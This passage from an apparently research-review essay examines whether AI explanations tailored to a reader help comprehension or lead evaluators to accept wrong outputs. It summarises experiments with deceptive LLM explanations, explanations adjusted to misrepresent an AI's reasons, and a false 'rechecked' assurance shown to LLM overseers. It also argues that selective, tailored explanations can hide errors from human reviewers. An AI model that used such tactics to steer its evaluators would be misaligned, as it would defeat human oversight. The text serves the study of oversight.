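Readers' odds of answering correctly were 3.82 times higher with an explanation tailored to their own profile than with one tailored to another reader's (95% confidence interval 2.36 to 6.18). The advantage was similar for both kinds of question. Longer reading does not explain it, since the median reading time was 38 seconds with the reader's own profile and 40 to 42 seconds in the other conditions.

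### Why the borrowed profile matters

Munduku also used each person's profile to order the explanation for exactly one other participant in the same language, so each order was shown once to the person whose writing had produced it and once to a stranger. This comparison was needed because the ordering rule might help any reader by tending to put something useful, such as the price, near the start. Comparing the tailored order only with a random one would not have ruled that out.

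Across all readers, the two conditions used the same orders, so the orders' general quality can't explain the gap of 20.5 percentage points. The gap must have come from matching the order to the reader or from chance, and the confidence interval makes chance unlikely. The result also passes the test that learning styles failed, because the order that suited one reader was worse for another. An order based on the average reader did no better than one tailored to a different reader.

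Even so, a gain this large from rearranging six sentences is surprising, and one preprint cannot establish it. The researchers recruited participants in lecture halls, on social media and in a group for doctoral students, and did not calculate in advance how many they needed. They finished collecting data at the end of September 2026, so others have had little time to repeat the experiment.

No condition used an order chosen by a careful writer to make the explanation flow. Twelve other people rated the coherence of an earlier version of the explanations 2.21 out of 3 on average. A well-edited explanation might have helped everyone as much as a personal order did. The language model, Mistral-7B, could in principle have produced one, since its input included what the recommendation was about. But it is small and old by current standards, so its 73.0% is a poor guide to what a better model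 could do with the same profile.

Participants also had to answer from memory. An evaluator can usually go back to the report, so an order that mainly aids memory would help her less.

The researchers found no reliable effect on acceptance, but with 122 answers in each condition, they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The recommendations had no right or wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether better comprehension led to better judgement.

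This is a matching explanation because it starts with what the evaluator already writes about. It ends with whatever she tends to leave out, and a higher average score does not show whether people also learned more from the sentences placed last for them. In the lawyer's report, the line about incomplete files might well be one of those sentences.

### Age, gender and personality

A profile like Munduku's requires samples of a reader's writing. Age, gender and personality would be easier to use, but Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) found in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* that they are mostly poor predictors of how well someone will understand an explanation.

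The study's 149 participants checked online comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or non-toxic. The system explained each decision by highlighting the ten words that had influenced it most. After up to 20 minutes, participants took a test on how the system worked, scored out of 15. The researchers then tried to predict the scores from age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits.

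Only age and one trait, openness to new ideas, made a significant difference. Older people and those more open to new ideas tended to score lower. On average, scores were about 1.1 points lower for every 20 years of age and about 0.5 points lower for each extra point on the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five traits together accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and question whether personalising explanations to such fine-grained characteristics is worthwhile.

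However, everyone in this study saw the same explanations, so it measured who understood them, not whether tailoring would have helped. The statistician and the lawyer might both score 70% on a common explanation, so that profession doesn't predict their scores, and still each score 85% on a version written for them.

The study also had little chance of detecting an effect of expertise, because nearly all participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 out of 10, with an average of 3.15. The results are discouraging for tailoring explanations by personality, but the study barely tested tailoring by prior knowledge.

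Nimmo and colleagues also asked participants how well they thought they had understood the system, and these ratings were essentially unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.014). In Munduku's experiment, by contrast, people felt they understood more and answered more questions correctly when the order was their own. Because readers' impressions of their own understanding are only sometimes accurate, a study that relies on them alone can't establish that tailoring improves comprehension.

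### Favourite actors and camera features

Tintarev and Masthoff examined how well people made decisions in four studies with 174 participants in total. Participants first said which features of a film or camera mattered to them. Some then read short explanations built around those features, such as a sentence naming a favourite actor. Others read about features that the system had not chosen for them, and a third group got a simple baseline, such as whether a film was on a list of the most popular films.

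Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they expected to like the item, learned more about it, and rated it again. If an explanation had given them an accurate impression, the second rating would be close to the first. The researchers therefore measured the size of the change, ignoring its direction, so a lower number is better. Participants learned more by reading Amazon reviews in the first three studies and by watching a short film in the fourth.

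| Study | Change in rating, personalised | Change in rating, not personalised | Satisfaction, personalised | Satisfaction, not personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first study | 1.40 | 1.14 | 3.09 | 2.50 |
| Films, second study | 1.33 | 0.96 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| Cameras | 1.88 | 1.14 | 3.27 | 2.38 |
| Short films | 1.69 | 1.78 | 3.21 | 3.51 |

Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was detrimental to decisions, though it may make people more satisfied. The claim about decisions is stronger than their results warrant. The evidence for harm comes mostly from the camera study, the only one in which personalised explanations did significantly worse than non-personalised ones, by a little over half a standard deviation. None of the studies found that personalisation improved decisions, though personalised explanations did slightly better in the fourth study, in which people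 judged the films by watching them.

Participants in the camera study could decline to give a first rating if they had no opinion, and 16.7% of ratings were missing for this reason with the non-personalised explanations, compared with 1.6% with the personalised ones. The non-personalised group may look more accurate partly because the calculation leaves out people who were unsure. This probably does not explain the whole difference. If everyone who declined had given a rating in the middle of the scale and missed by 3 points, the most that such a rating can miss by, the average change would still be larger with personalised explanations (about 1.9 points) than without (about 1.5).

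The missing ratings show that personalised explanations made people more willing to form an opinion about a camera, but those opinions were less accurate. An evaluator who reacted the same way would hesitate over fewer reports without judging them any better.

Personalisation may have done badly because people don't know which features will determine whether they like something. Tintarev and Masthoff note that an actor can be good in one film and bad in another, so a favourite actor is a poor guide to a film. For the cameras, the non-personalised explanations always gave the type, brand and price. The researchers chose these features after asking 11 university staff and photography club members which ones mattered most. Only 8% of the choices in the personalised condition were for the same three. The standard explanation may therefore have given many people useful information they would not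 have asked for, which is the purpose of a gap-filling explanation.

These explanations were two or three sentences long and came from simple templates. A language model could describe a camera in far more detail, but it would have the same problem if it relied on what buyers think they need to know.

### The explanation people like and the one that helps

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) directly examines the gap between preference and performance. Participants guided a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Participants had learned to recognise the signs of a faulty explanation, such as a mention of the weather, so they could catch the errors if they paid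 attention to the explanations.

Each explanation was a sentence, a picture with the important areas coloured in, or a decision tree, which is a diagram that leads through a series of true-or-false conditions to a recommendation. In the first experiment, 30 people used all three. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations with sentences than with pictures. But decision trees led to the fewest consecutive mistakes, perhaps because they made it easier to see what had gone wrong. When the researchers grouped people by their favourite format, they found no sign that people performed best with their favourite. A sample of 30 is small for this comparison, but the result fits the research on learning styles.

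In the second experiment, with 60 people, the assistant chose the format for each person. One version followed the person's preferences, using yes-or-no feedback after each junction. Another balanced preference against performance with the formula

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

Here d_P gives each format a probability based on how much the person likes it, and d_T gives each a probability based on how few mistakes the person makes with it. The assistant picked a format using the combined probabilities, d_B. The weight λ depended on a prediction of which way the person would turn. If the assistant predicted an 80% chance that the person would turn correctly, λ was 0.8 and preference counted more than performance. If it predicted an 80% chance of a particular wrong turn, λ was 0.2 and performance counted more.

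People accepted significantly more wrong recommendations and took longer routes when the assistant followed only their preferences than when it balanced the two. They gave the preference-only assistant better feedback during the drive, but afterwards they did not seem to think it had suited their preferences any better. Each person compared the balanced version with one of four alternatives, so each comparison had only about 15 people.

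The balanced assistant knew the correct turn at every junction, an advantage most systems lack. A system that knew which reports were wrong would not need the lawyer to check them. A system without that knowledge could, at best, learn which explanations help her from past reports whose errors have since been discovered. The experiment also found no significant difference between the balanced assistant and one that gave everyone explanations in sentences. If a single format works well for most people, choosing one for each person may add little.

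Giving people the kind of explanation they ask for does not reliably raise their ratings of it either. In *Mind the Prompt*, 32 people rated the detail, tone and format of explanations of a robot team's plan. They then chose what they wanted for each of the three, and rated a new explanation written to match. Across two planning problems, 85 of the 192 ratings went up, 53 went down and 54 stayed the same. Most participants reported that the new explanation helped them understand the plan, but the study did not test their understanding.

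### Can a model write for a particular reader?

Telling a model who the reader is can help only if the model adapts its explanation to that reader. Joshi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 does so by asking it to answer 400 "why" questions at three levels: elementary school, high school and graduate school. Raters, acting as teachers, judged which level each explanation suited without knowing which one the researchers had requested. Their majority judgment matched the requested level about 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They thought most of the explanations suited high-school readers.

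The raters could tell the levels apart. For 40 of the questions, the researchers had collected explanations from the web, taking the graduate ones from research papers and the elementary school ones from a forum for simple explanations. Raters matched 79% of these to the right level.

GPT-4's explanations grew from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 8.5 for graduate school, and it used more uncommon words. But the three sets overlapped heavily on a standard measure of reading difficulty, with most explanations falling between high-school and college level. Three smaller models, which the researchers assessed only with automatic measures, showed similar overlaps.

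Joshi and colleagues then asked adults with different levels of education whether explanations told them something new that they could connect to what they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had placed at the requested level, which made the test favourable to GPT-4. Even so, physics graduates found a graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of the questions. Across all groups, people found explanations from the web about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. The study again measured what people reported learning, not what they could correctly answer.

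Results with a newer model are mixed. In *Mind the Prompt*, five computer scientists read explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried to identify the intended reader. They were right 62.4% of the time on a farming problem, which was better than on the construction one. They recognised 90% of the farming explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts, which is worse than guessing. *Mind the Prompt* suggests that technical terms from the underlying plans, such as "Pareto optimality", may have made explanations look as if they were for experts. Five raters from one field are not enough to establish how well the model did, and more recent models may do considerably better.

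These failures also affect how to interpret other experiments. If a study finds that tailoring made no difference, the model may not have tailored its explanations very much. Researchers can check this by asking people to match each explanation to its intended reader before testing comprehension.

### Which information about a reader helps?

In principle, the strongest case is for tailoring an explanation to what the reader already knows. If the lawyer does not know what a margin of error is, an explanation that relies on the term will fail, whatever her age or personality. But most of the support comes from research on teaching, and systems often have to guess what a reader knows from something else. Joshi and colleagues used the highest level of education, which is a crude guide because a physics graduate may be a beginner in employment law.

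It would be more reliable to find out what the evaluator knows about the subject. *ELI-WHY* used a similar approach. Learners who found nothing new in an explanation got one from the next level up, and those who couldn't connect it to what they knew got one from the next level down. A system could do the same in conversation, without storing a profile.

The best direct evidence is for tailoring to ways of reading, but it comes from one experiment. Munduku needed only four short texts from each person, and a system that has worked with an evaluator for months would have far more. A system may also be able to ask readers what matters to them. In an earlier study that Munduku describes, readers rated the importance of each piece of information, and the effect of ordering an explanation by those ratings depended on how much time they had to read it. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly,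 so it is unclear whether the profile captured something that readers could not have said themselves. The camera study suggests that what people say matters to them can be a poor guide.

Age, gender and personality have the least support as a basis for tailoring. They predicted little about who understood the toxicity classifier, and there is no obvious way to use them to improve an explanation. Knowing that the lawyer is 55 and extroverted would not help determine whether to define a statistical term or where to put the sentence about missing applicants.

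A record of how she reads would be more useful for that decision, but would not settle it. If she rarely writes about how data were collected, Munduku's rule would put the sentence about data collection near the end. A system could use the same profile to put that sentence first. This might make the explanation harder for her to follow, but it would make her more likely to ask who the missing applicants were. Munduku's experiment did not test this kind of order.

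## Do tailored explanations make people accept wrong outputs?

Tailoring may help the lawyer understand her explanation without helping her notice that its finding is false. It can also make people agree with an AI system more often. In the most direct experiment so far, explanations built from people's own decision criteria increased agreement with the system's predictions in two of three tasks. There is much less evidence on whether people also accept more wrong outputs, because researchers often report overall agreement without separating the cases in which the system was wrong.

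### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Even an untailored explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system classified the statement as true or false, and participants could change their answer. Some saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation for it. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called a true statement false or a false one true.

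Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone did. They increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, though this may be partly because ratings had more room to change in the deceptive direction. If someone rates a true statement 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

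Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. This offers some protection against bad reasoning, but not against valid reasoning from a false premise. The lawyer's explanation is an example of the latter, since a gap of one percentage point really would be a weak basis for a claim. Participants' trust in AI and their tendency to reflect before answering did not necessarily affect how much deceptive explanations swayed them.

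Danry and colleagues designed these explanations to mislead. More often, a system explains a wrong answer in the same way as a right one because it hasn't detected the mistake. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues studied this case with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants read facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw only the prediction, while three other groups also read GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

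People followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their decisions were no more accurate. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues separated the cases in which GPT-4o was right from those in which it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who also read an explanation followed more predictions, and much of the increase came from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and they made people take much longer to decide.

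In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with a financial incentive to get them right. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. With these figures, they raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, and by 3.4 points if it is right 90% of the time. A hospital might reasonably welcome that gain, but its doctors would make more mistakes in the cases where they need to overrule the AI.

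Other results are less certain. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers in fluent prose, but 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. In August 2026, the researchers revised their paper to report that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested were not statistically significant (P = 0.055). They conclude in the revised abstract that no single kind works best for every task.

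### When explanations lead to rejection

When an AI recommends rejecting something, a good explanation can make people more willing to reject it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for new ventures and technologies. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation alone, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

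The proposals were real submissions to a competition run by MIT Solve, and the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports the findings of a newer version of the paper. Recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions only when they came without reasons, even though evaluators followed recommendations with reasons more often.

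The reasons mattered most when the model recommended rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that they led evaluators to advance fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the experts wanted to advance. Wright adds that evaluators made fewer "productive overrides" of wrong recommendations. The paper attributes this to evaluators relying on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

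In this experiment, evaluators had to judge the model's recommendation, not just the proposal. An evaluator who followed a wrong recommendation to reject a proposal had therefore accepted a wrong output, which counts as a missed error. Counting only how many proposals evaluators advanced would make them look stricter, when they were deferring more to the model. The experts' verdict, used as the benchmark, is only a considered opinion about which ideas deserved another look, and some of the rejected proposals might have failed anyway.

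An elaborate explanation can also make an overseer more suspicious of correct work, at least when the overseer is a language model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. In each of 19 tasks, the recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem.

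Chen and colleagues varied how much the recommending assistant appeared to have checked. Some recommendations came with no account of the work, and others with a four-step summary or a longer walk-through of every requirement. The most elaborate version added an assurance that the assistant had rechecked one particular requirement. That assurance was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement. The explanations came from templates and were the same for all five overseers.

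These accounts did not lead the overseers to accept more errors. The overseers caught 99.3% of errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%. In the worst case, one model's wrongful rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. Most of the overall increase came from three open-weight models, while the two Claude models barely changed.

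Some wrongful rejections occurred because some versions of the task did not label each review with the restaurant's name. When labels were missing, the overseer's stated reason for about 60% of wrongful rejections was that it could not match the evidence to the restaurant. Adding labels eliminated this reason and many of the rejections, but the susceptible models still rejected some correct work, more often when the account was longer.

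This experiment is reassuring about visible errors, but Chen and colleagues note that it does not address concealed ones, such as the applicants missing from the lawyer's report. Because the lawyer is a person, the experiments with medical students and GPT-4o's predictions are also relevant, and in those, explanations made people accept more wrong advice.

### Explanations that reflect the reader's own criteria

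None of these explanations was tailored to its reader, but people's opinion of an AI assistant can depend on whether it seems to share their views. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles with help from GPT. They tended to agree with its explanations and grew more confident, even when its answer differed from the reference label. Their comments suggested they judged the assistant partly by its clarity and how well it matched their own views.

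Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested the effect of this match directly in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions*. Their experiment had 167 participants and three tasks: predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date with the same person.

Participants first made some decisions without AI. The researchers used these to estimate how much each person relied on different criteria, such as whether they relied more on education or on age when judging income. In the main part of the experiment, participants made 50 more decisions. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation that highlighted certain criteria, and then gave a final answer.

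The researchers never changed the AI's prediction. They changed only the explanation, by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's:

v(α) = α v_user + (1 − α) v_AI

Here v_AI holds the weights the AI gave to each criterion, v_user holds the participant's estimated weights, and v(α) holds the weights used for the explanation. The explanation reflects only the AI's criteria when α is 0 and only the participant's when α is 1.

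For example, suppose an AI bases an income prediction 60% on occupation, 30% on education and 10% on age. A participant would instead give 10% to occupation, 30% to education and 60% to age. With α at 0.75, the explanation gives 22.5% to occupation, 30% to education and 47.5% to age. The AI relied mostly on occupation, but the participant reads that age mattered most, as she would have expected.

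This goes further than the lawyer's explanation, which leaves out an important fact but truthfully describes how the system reached its finding. Yang and colleagues describe their adjustments as inaccurate but still plausible. Their experiment therefore tests an extreme form of matching, in which the explanation can misrepresent the AI's reasons to make them resemble the reader's. The results may not apply to a system that only chooses which of its true reasons to mention first.

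Each participant saw ten explanations at each of five values of α, in random order, and did not know that the researchers had adjusted them. The experiment compared agreement with these explanations to agreement with those at α = 0, so any change came from the adjustment and not from having an explanation. This tests tailoring better than comparing a tailored explanation with none.

In the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher. The same was true in the dating task, where Yang and colleagues also saw an increase at 0.25. In the recidivism task, agreement did not change significantly at any value of α.

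The income result matters most for evaluators because the question has a factual answer, and an explanation that mentions the reader's favourite criteria doesn't make the prediction any more likely to be right. Dating is more a matter of preference, so people may have weaker grounds for resisting a suggestion, which could explain why a smaller adjustment was enough. But with only ten decisions per person at each value of α, the experiment could easily have missed small effects in the other two tasks.

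Yang and colleagues also found that alignment made participants "more uniformly susceptible". One possible reason is that an ordinary explanation matches some people's criteria and clashes with others', whereas an aligned one matches everyone's. That would weaken the check when a company asks a statistician and a lawyer to review the same report. A shared explanation might leave one of them unconvinced, but versions built around each person's criteria may satisfy both.

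### More trust, but no better decisions

Participants in the recidivism task did not agree with the AI more often when its explanations reflected their own criteria, but they did report significantly more trust and satisfaction. The increase was most noticeable when α was 0.75 or higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants remained cautious in their decisions because the stakes were high, but warn that people might come to rely on the AI too much without realising it.

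High stakes could plausibly explain the caution, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend may be harder than predicting income, or participants may have had firmer opinions about it. The stakes were also imaginary, since nobody's freedom depended on the answers. An evaluator whose approval has real consequences might be more careful than these participants, or might become less careful after approving hundreds of similar reports.

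This experiment also did not follow people for long enough to show whether the extra trust would eventually affect their decisions. Someone who trusts a system more may check its next report less thoroughly. The immediate problem is that companies often measure trust and satisfaction. If the lawyer's employer asked her whether the explanations had improved, she might say yes, and her employer might conclude that the reports were now safer to approve.

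### What people think of adjusted explanations

After the main part of the experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustments to the explanations and asked whether they were acceptable. In the recidivism task, 71.8% disagreed with the adjustments. Participants were more accepting in the dating task.

Participants generally expected disclosure of the adjustment, even in tasks where they found it more acceptable. In the recidivism task, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory.

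These answers concern explanations that could misrepresent how an AI reached its prediction. People might object less to a system that defined statistical terms for a lawyer but not for a statistician. Participants may also have demanded disclosure so strongly partly because they had just discovered that the explanations they had been reading were not what they seemed.

The answers also don't show that disclosure would have changed anyone's decisions, because participants learned of the adjustment only after making them. Carrella and colleagues' warnings about personality-tailored adverts did not remove the adverts' advantage, so a notice above the lawyer's explanation might have little effect. Yang and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with ways to verify the AI's claims. The lawyer would learn from a notice that the system had chosen its emphasis for her, but she would still need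 a way to find out what it had left out.

### Adjusting explanations to improve decisions

Knowledge of how people respond to explanations can also be used to help them make better decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used a model that predicted people's reactions to adjust explanations, aiming to get people to follow an AI's recommendation when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong.

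Li and Yin tried this with four tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in short texts, and detecting toxic language in short texts. Each participant made 15 decisions in one task. In all, 276 people saw adjusted explanations and 603 saw ordinary ones from two standard techniques that score how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer.

Adjusted explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic language, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time and had little room to improve. Accuracy improved on the recidivism task even though Yang and colleagues found no significant change in agreement. This can happen if people follow more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones.

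Participants rated the adjusted explanations no more or less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. The same approach could also worsen people's decisions without their noticing. Readers' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether an adjustment has helped or harmed them.

The model of human behaviour described people in general, so the system did not distinguish between people who judged the same case with an adjusted explanation. Li and Yin therefore did not test tailoring to individuals.

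The improvement also depended on a reasonable estimate of which recommendations were wrong. That requirement is still demanding, though less so than for Silva and colleagues' driving assistant, which had the correct turn for every junction. The system that checked the aptitude test had no sign that its finding was false. If it had adjusted the lawyer's explanation to help her reach the decision its finding supported, it would have encouraged her to approve the report.

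Li and Yin also mention an earlier experiment, *Selective Explanations* (2023), in which Lai and colleagues aligned an AI's explanations with people's own reasons for their decisions. According to Li and Yin, this can increase agreement between people's decisions and the AI's predictions. That is consistent with what Yang and colleagues later found for income and dating, but agreement alone is not enough to tell whether people became better or worse at judging the predictions.

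### More agreement with which outputs?

Suppose an AI makes 100 predictions and gets 80 right. With untailored explanations, an evaluator agrees with 80 predictions, of which 68 are right and 12 are wrong. With tailored explanations, she agrees with 85. The table shows three ways those 85 could split between right and wrong predictions. Each prediction is a choice between two answers, so she is correct when she follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one.

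| | Right predictions followed, out of 80 | Wrong predictions followed, out of 20 | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untailored explanations | 68 | 12 | 80 | 76 |
| Tailored, extra agreement only on right predictions | 73 | 12 | 85 | 81 |
| Tailored, a quarter of all disagreements disappear | 71 | 14 | 85 | 77 |
| Tailored, extra agreement only on wrong predictions | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |

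A study that reported only agreement would show the same increase of five percentage points in all three cases, even though the evaluator makes five more correct decisions in one case and five fewer in another.

A useful starting assumption is that tailoring removes a quarter of all disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. The evaluator originally disagreed with 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones. With tailoring, she accepts 3 of those right predictions and 2 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy improves slightly, but she misses two more errors. Khanna and colleagues found the same trade-off with untailored explanations, and overall accuracy would again not show it.

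Researchers don't need an elaborate experiment to distinguish these cases. If a task has two possible answers, the number of wrong predictions that people followed is

W = ½ (A − C + E)

where A is the number of predictions they followed, C is the number of correct decisions they made, and E is the number of wrong predictions the AI made. In the case just described, W = ½ (85 − 77 + 20) = 14. Reporting agreement, accuracy and the AI's own error rate together would therefore be enough.

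In their conference presentation, Yang and colleagues report changes in agreement for each task and each value of α, but they do not separate right predictions from wrong ones. They state in the abstract that alignment did not improve decisions in the recidivism task, but they give no comparable result for the income task. Agreement rose in the income task, and its data include a correct answer for every case.

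Agreement probably rose on wrong predictions too, although this is an inference rather than a measurement. The researchers chose α at random, so an explanation was no more likely to match a participant's criteria when the prediction was right. A participant who took the match as a good sign would have done so whether the prediction was right or wrong. As α increased, the explanation also revealed less about what the AI had actually relied on, so participants had less chance to notice a bad reason.

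Silva and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their driving experiment, because they counted the wrong recommendations that people accepted. But the significant difference was between two assistants that both adapted to the individual, so the result shows that one way of tailoring can be worse than another, not that tailoring is worse than giving everyone the same explanation.

Li and Yin measured separately how often people followed wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones, but did not tailor their adjustments to individuals. Marusich and colleagues distinguished the two mistakes in a similar way, but did not tailor their explanations at all. Neither study compared tailored and untailored explanations of the same wrong output, which is the comparison needed for an evaluator such as the lawyer. Tailoring can make people agree with an AI more often, but they miss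 more errors only if they also agree more often with its wrong outputs. Few studies report whether they do.

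## How can a tailored explanation keep an evaluator from seeing an error?

A tailored explanation can hide an error even when everything in it except the mistaken finding is true, because the choice of sentences affects what the reader checks. The lawyer, for example, spent the time she had on the statute and never asked about the missing applicants.

A tailored explanation can keep an evaluator from seeing an error in three ways. It can repeat what she would have checked anyway, agree with something she already believes so that she checks less carefully, or leave out a fact she could not have supplied herself. Experiments offer some support for the effect of agreement, but the case for the other two rests mostly on reasoning. Evaluators who know that a system selects what to tell them can sometimes correct for this, but they tend to correct too little, and in some cases they can infer nothing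 from the selection. Hearing from an opposing adviser helps if that adviser knows about the error.

### Repeating what the reader already checks

An evaluator rarely has time to check every part of a report, so she relies on habits. The lawyer always looks at the statute, the legal standard and the strength of the claim. An explanation matched to her habits directs her to those same parts. She confirms that the quotation from the statute is correct, but learns only what she would have found on her own.

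An explanation that discusses the statute but not the sample may contain nothing that misleads the evaluator. It does harm only in comparison with another explanation that might have included a paragraph on the sample. But she may also overestimate how much of the report she has covered, because reading about the statute and then checking it can feel like two separate checks.

### Agreeing with what the reader believes

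People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe and to give too little weight to information against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Many evaluators believe that the system they are checking is usually right. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of people who held this belief because the researchers had told them, truthfully, that a model was usually but not always correct.

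In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right for three of the four.

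Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. They still showed some ability to recognise its mistakes. On average, their confidence in the model's answer rose by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 82% when it was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong.

The researchers examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. A model that contradicts itself less often would give people fewer chances to find the right answer this way.

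The second study gave people more time and let them check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened among later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Final accuracy was about 74%, roughly what they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Ten other people who did the research without AI scored 73%.

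The researchers suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true claims. Each accurate quotation from the statute could have the same effect on the lawyer. But the study cannot rule out that GPT-4 was wrong mainly on questions where the material online is misleading, in which case even someone who researched with an open mind would have moved in the wrong direction.

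Neither study tailored anything to the individual. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it shows what happens when an adviser agrees with a person's own answer. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Participants gave an initial answer, and in 448 sessions they then discussed the claim with a single GPT-4o adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser a side at random, so it was right about half the time and agreed with the participant about half the time.

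| Participant's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Participant right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | The same right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |

People who started with the wrong answer usually corrected it when the adviser disagreed and usually kept it when the adviser agreed. When the adviser agreed with their wrong answer, 4 of 43 people with mainstream views corrected it, compared with 13 of 47 sceptics.

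The last row shows that opposing people can also mislead them, since a wrong adviser talked people out of about half of their right answers. Agreeing with a reader is more likely to leave an existing error in place, one she might otherwise have reconsidered, than to create a new one. If the lawyer already believes that aptitude tests are generally fair, an explanation that appeals to this belief gives her no reason to look for missing applicants. Yang and colleagues found that, at least in some tasks, people agreed more often with explanations built from their own criteria. This is consistent with the lawyer example, although the study did not measure how carefully people checked.

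### Leaving out what the reader cannot supply

If neither explanation of the aptitude test had mentioned the incomplete files, the statistician might still have asked about them, because he knows that studies lose participants, who often differ from those who remain. The lawyer would have needed someone to tell her. The omission would therefore keep her from seeing the problem but barely hinder him, and a profile can reveal which reader it would mislead.

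A tailored explanation can hide an error without the system intending it. If the system keeps its explanation concise and relevant, it will probably cut whatever the reader seems least interested in. People are often uninterested in a subject because they know little about it, so the system will tend to make cuts where the reader is least able to notice them.

The errors will also tend to fall where the evaluator is most ready to defer. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people who could consult a model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that part of the original success came from participants using a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they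 didn't.

Deferring to the model on unfamiliar subjects works well if the model is reliable on them. But an evaluator who does this gives the least scrutiny to the parts of a report she understands least, and if the explanation also leaves out those parts, nobody examines them.

### One reviewer and ten aspects

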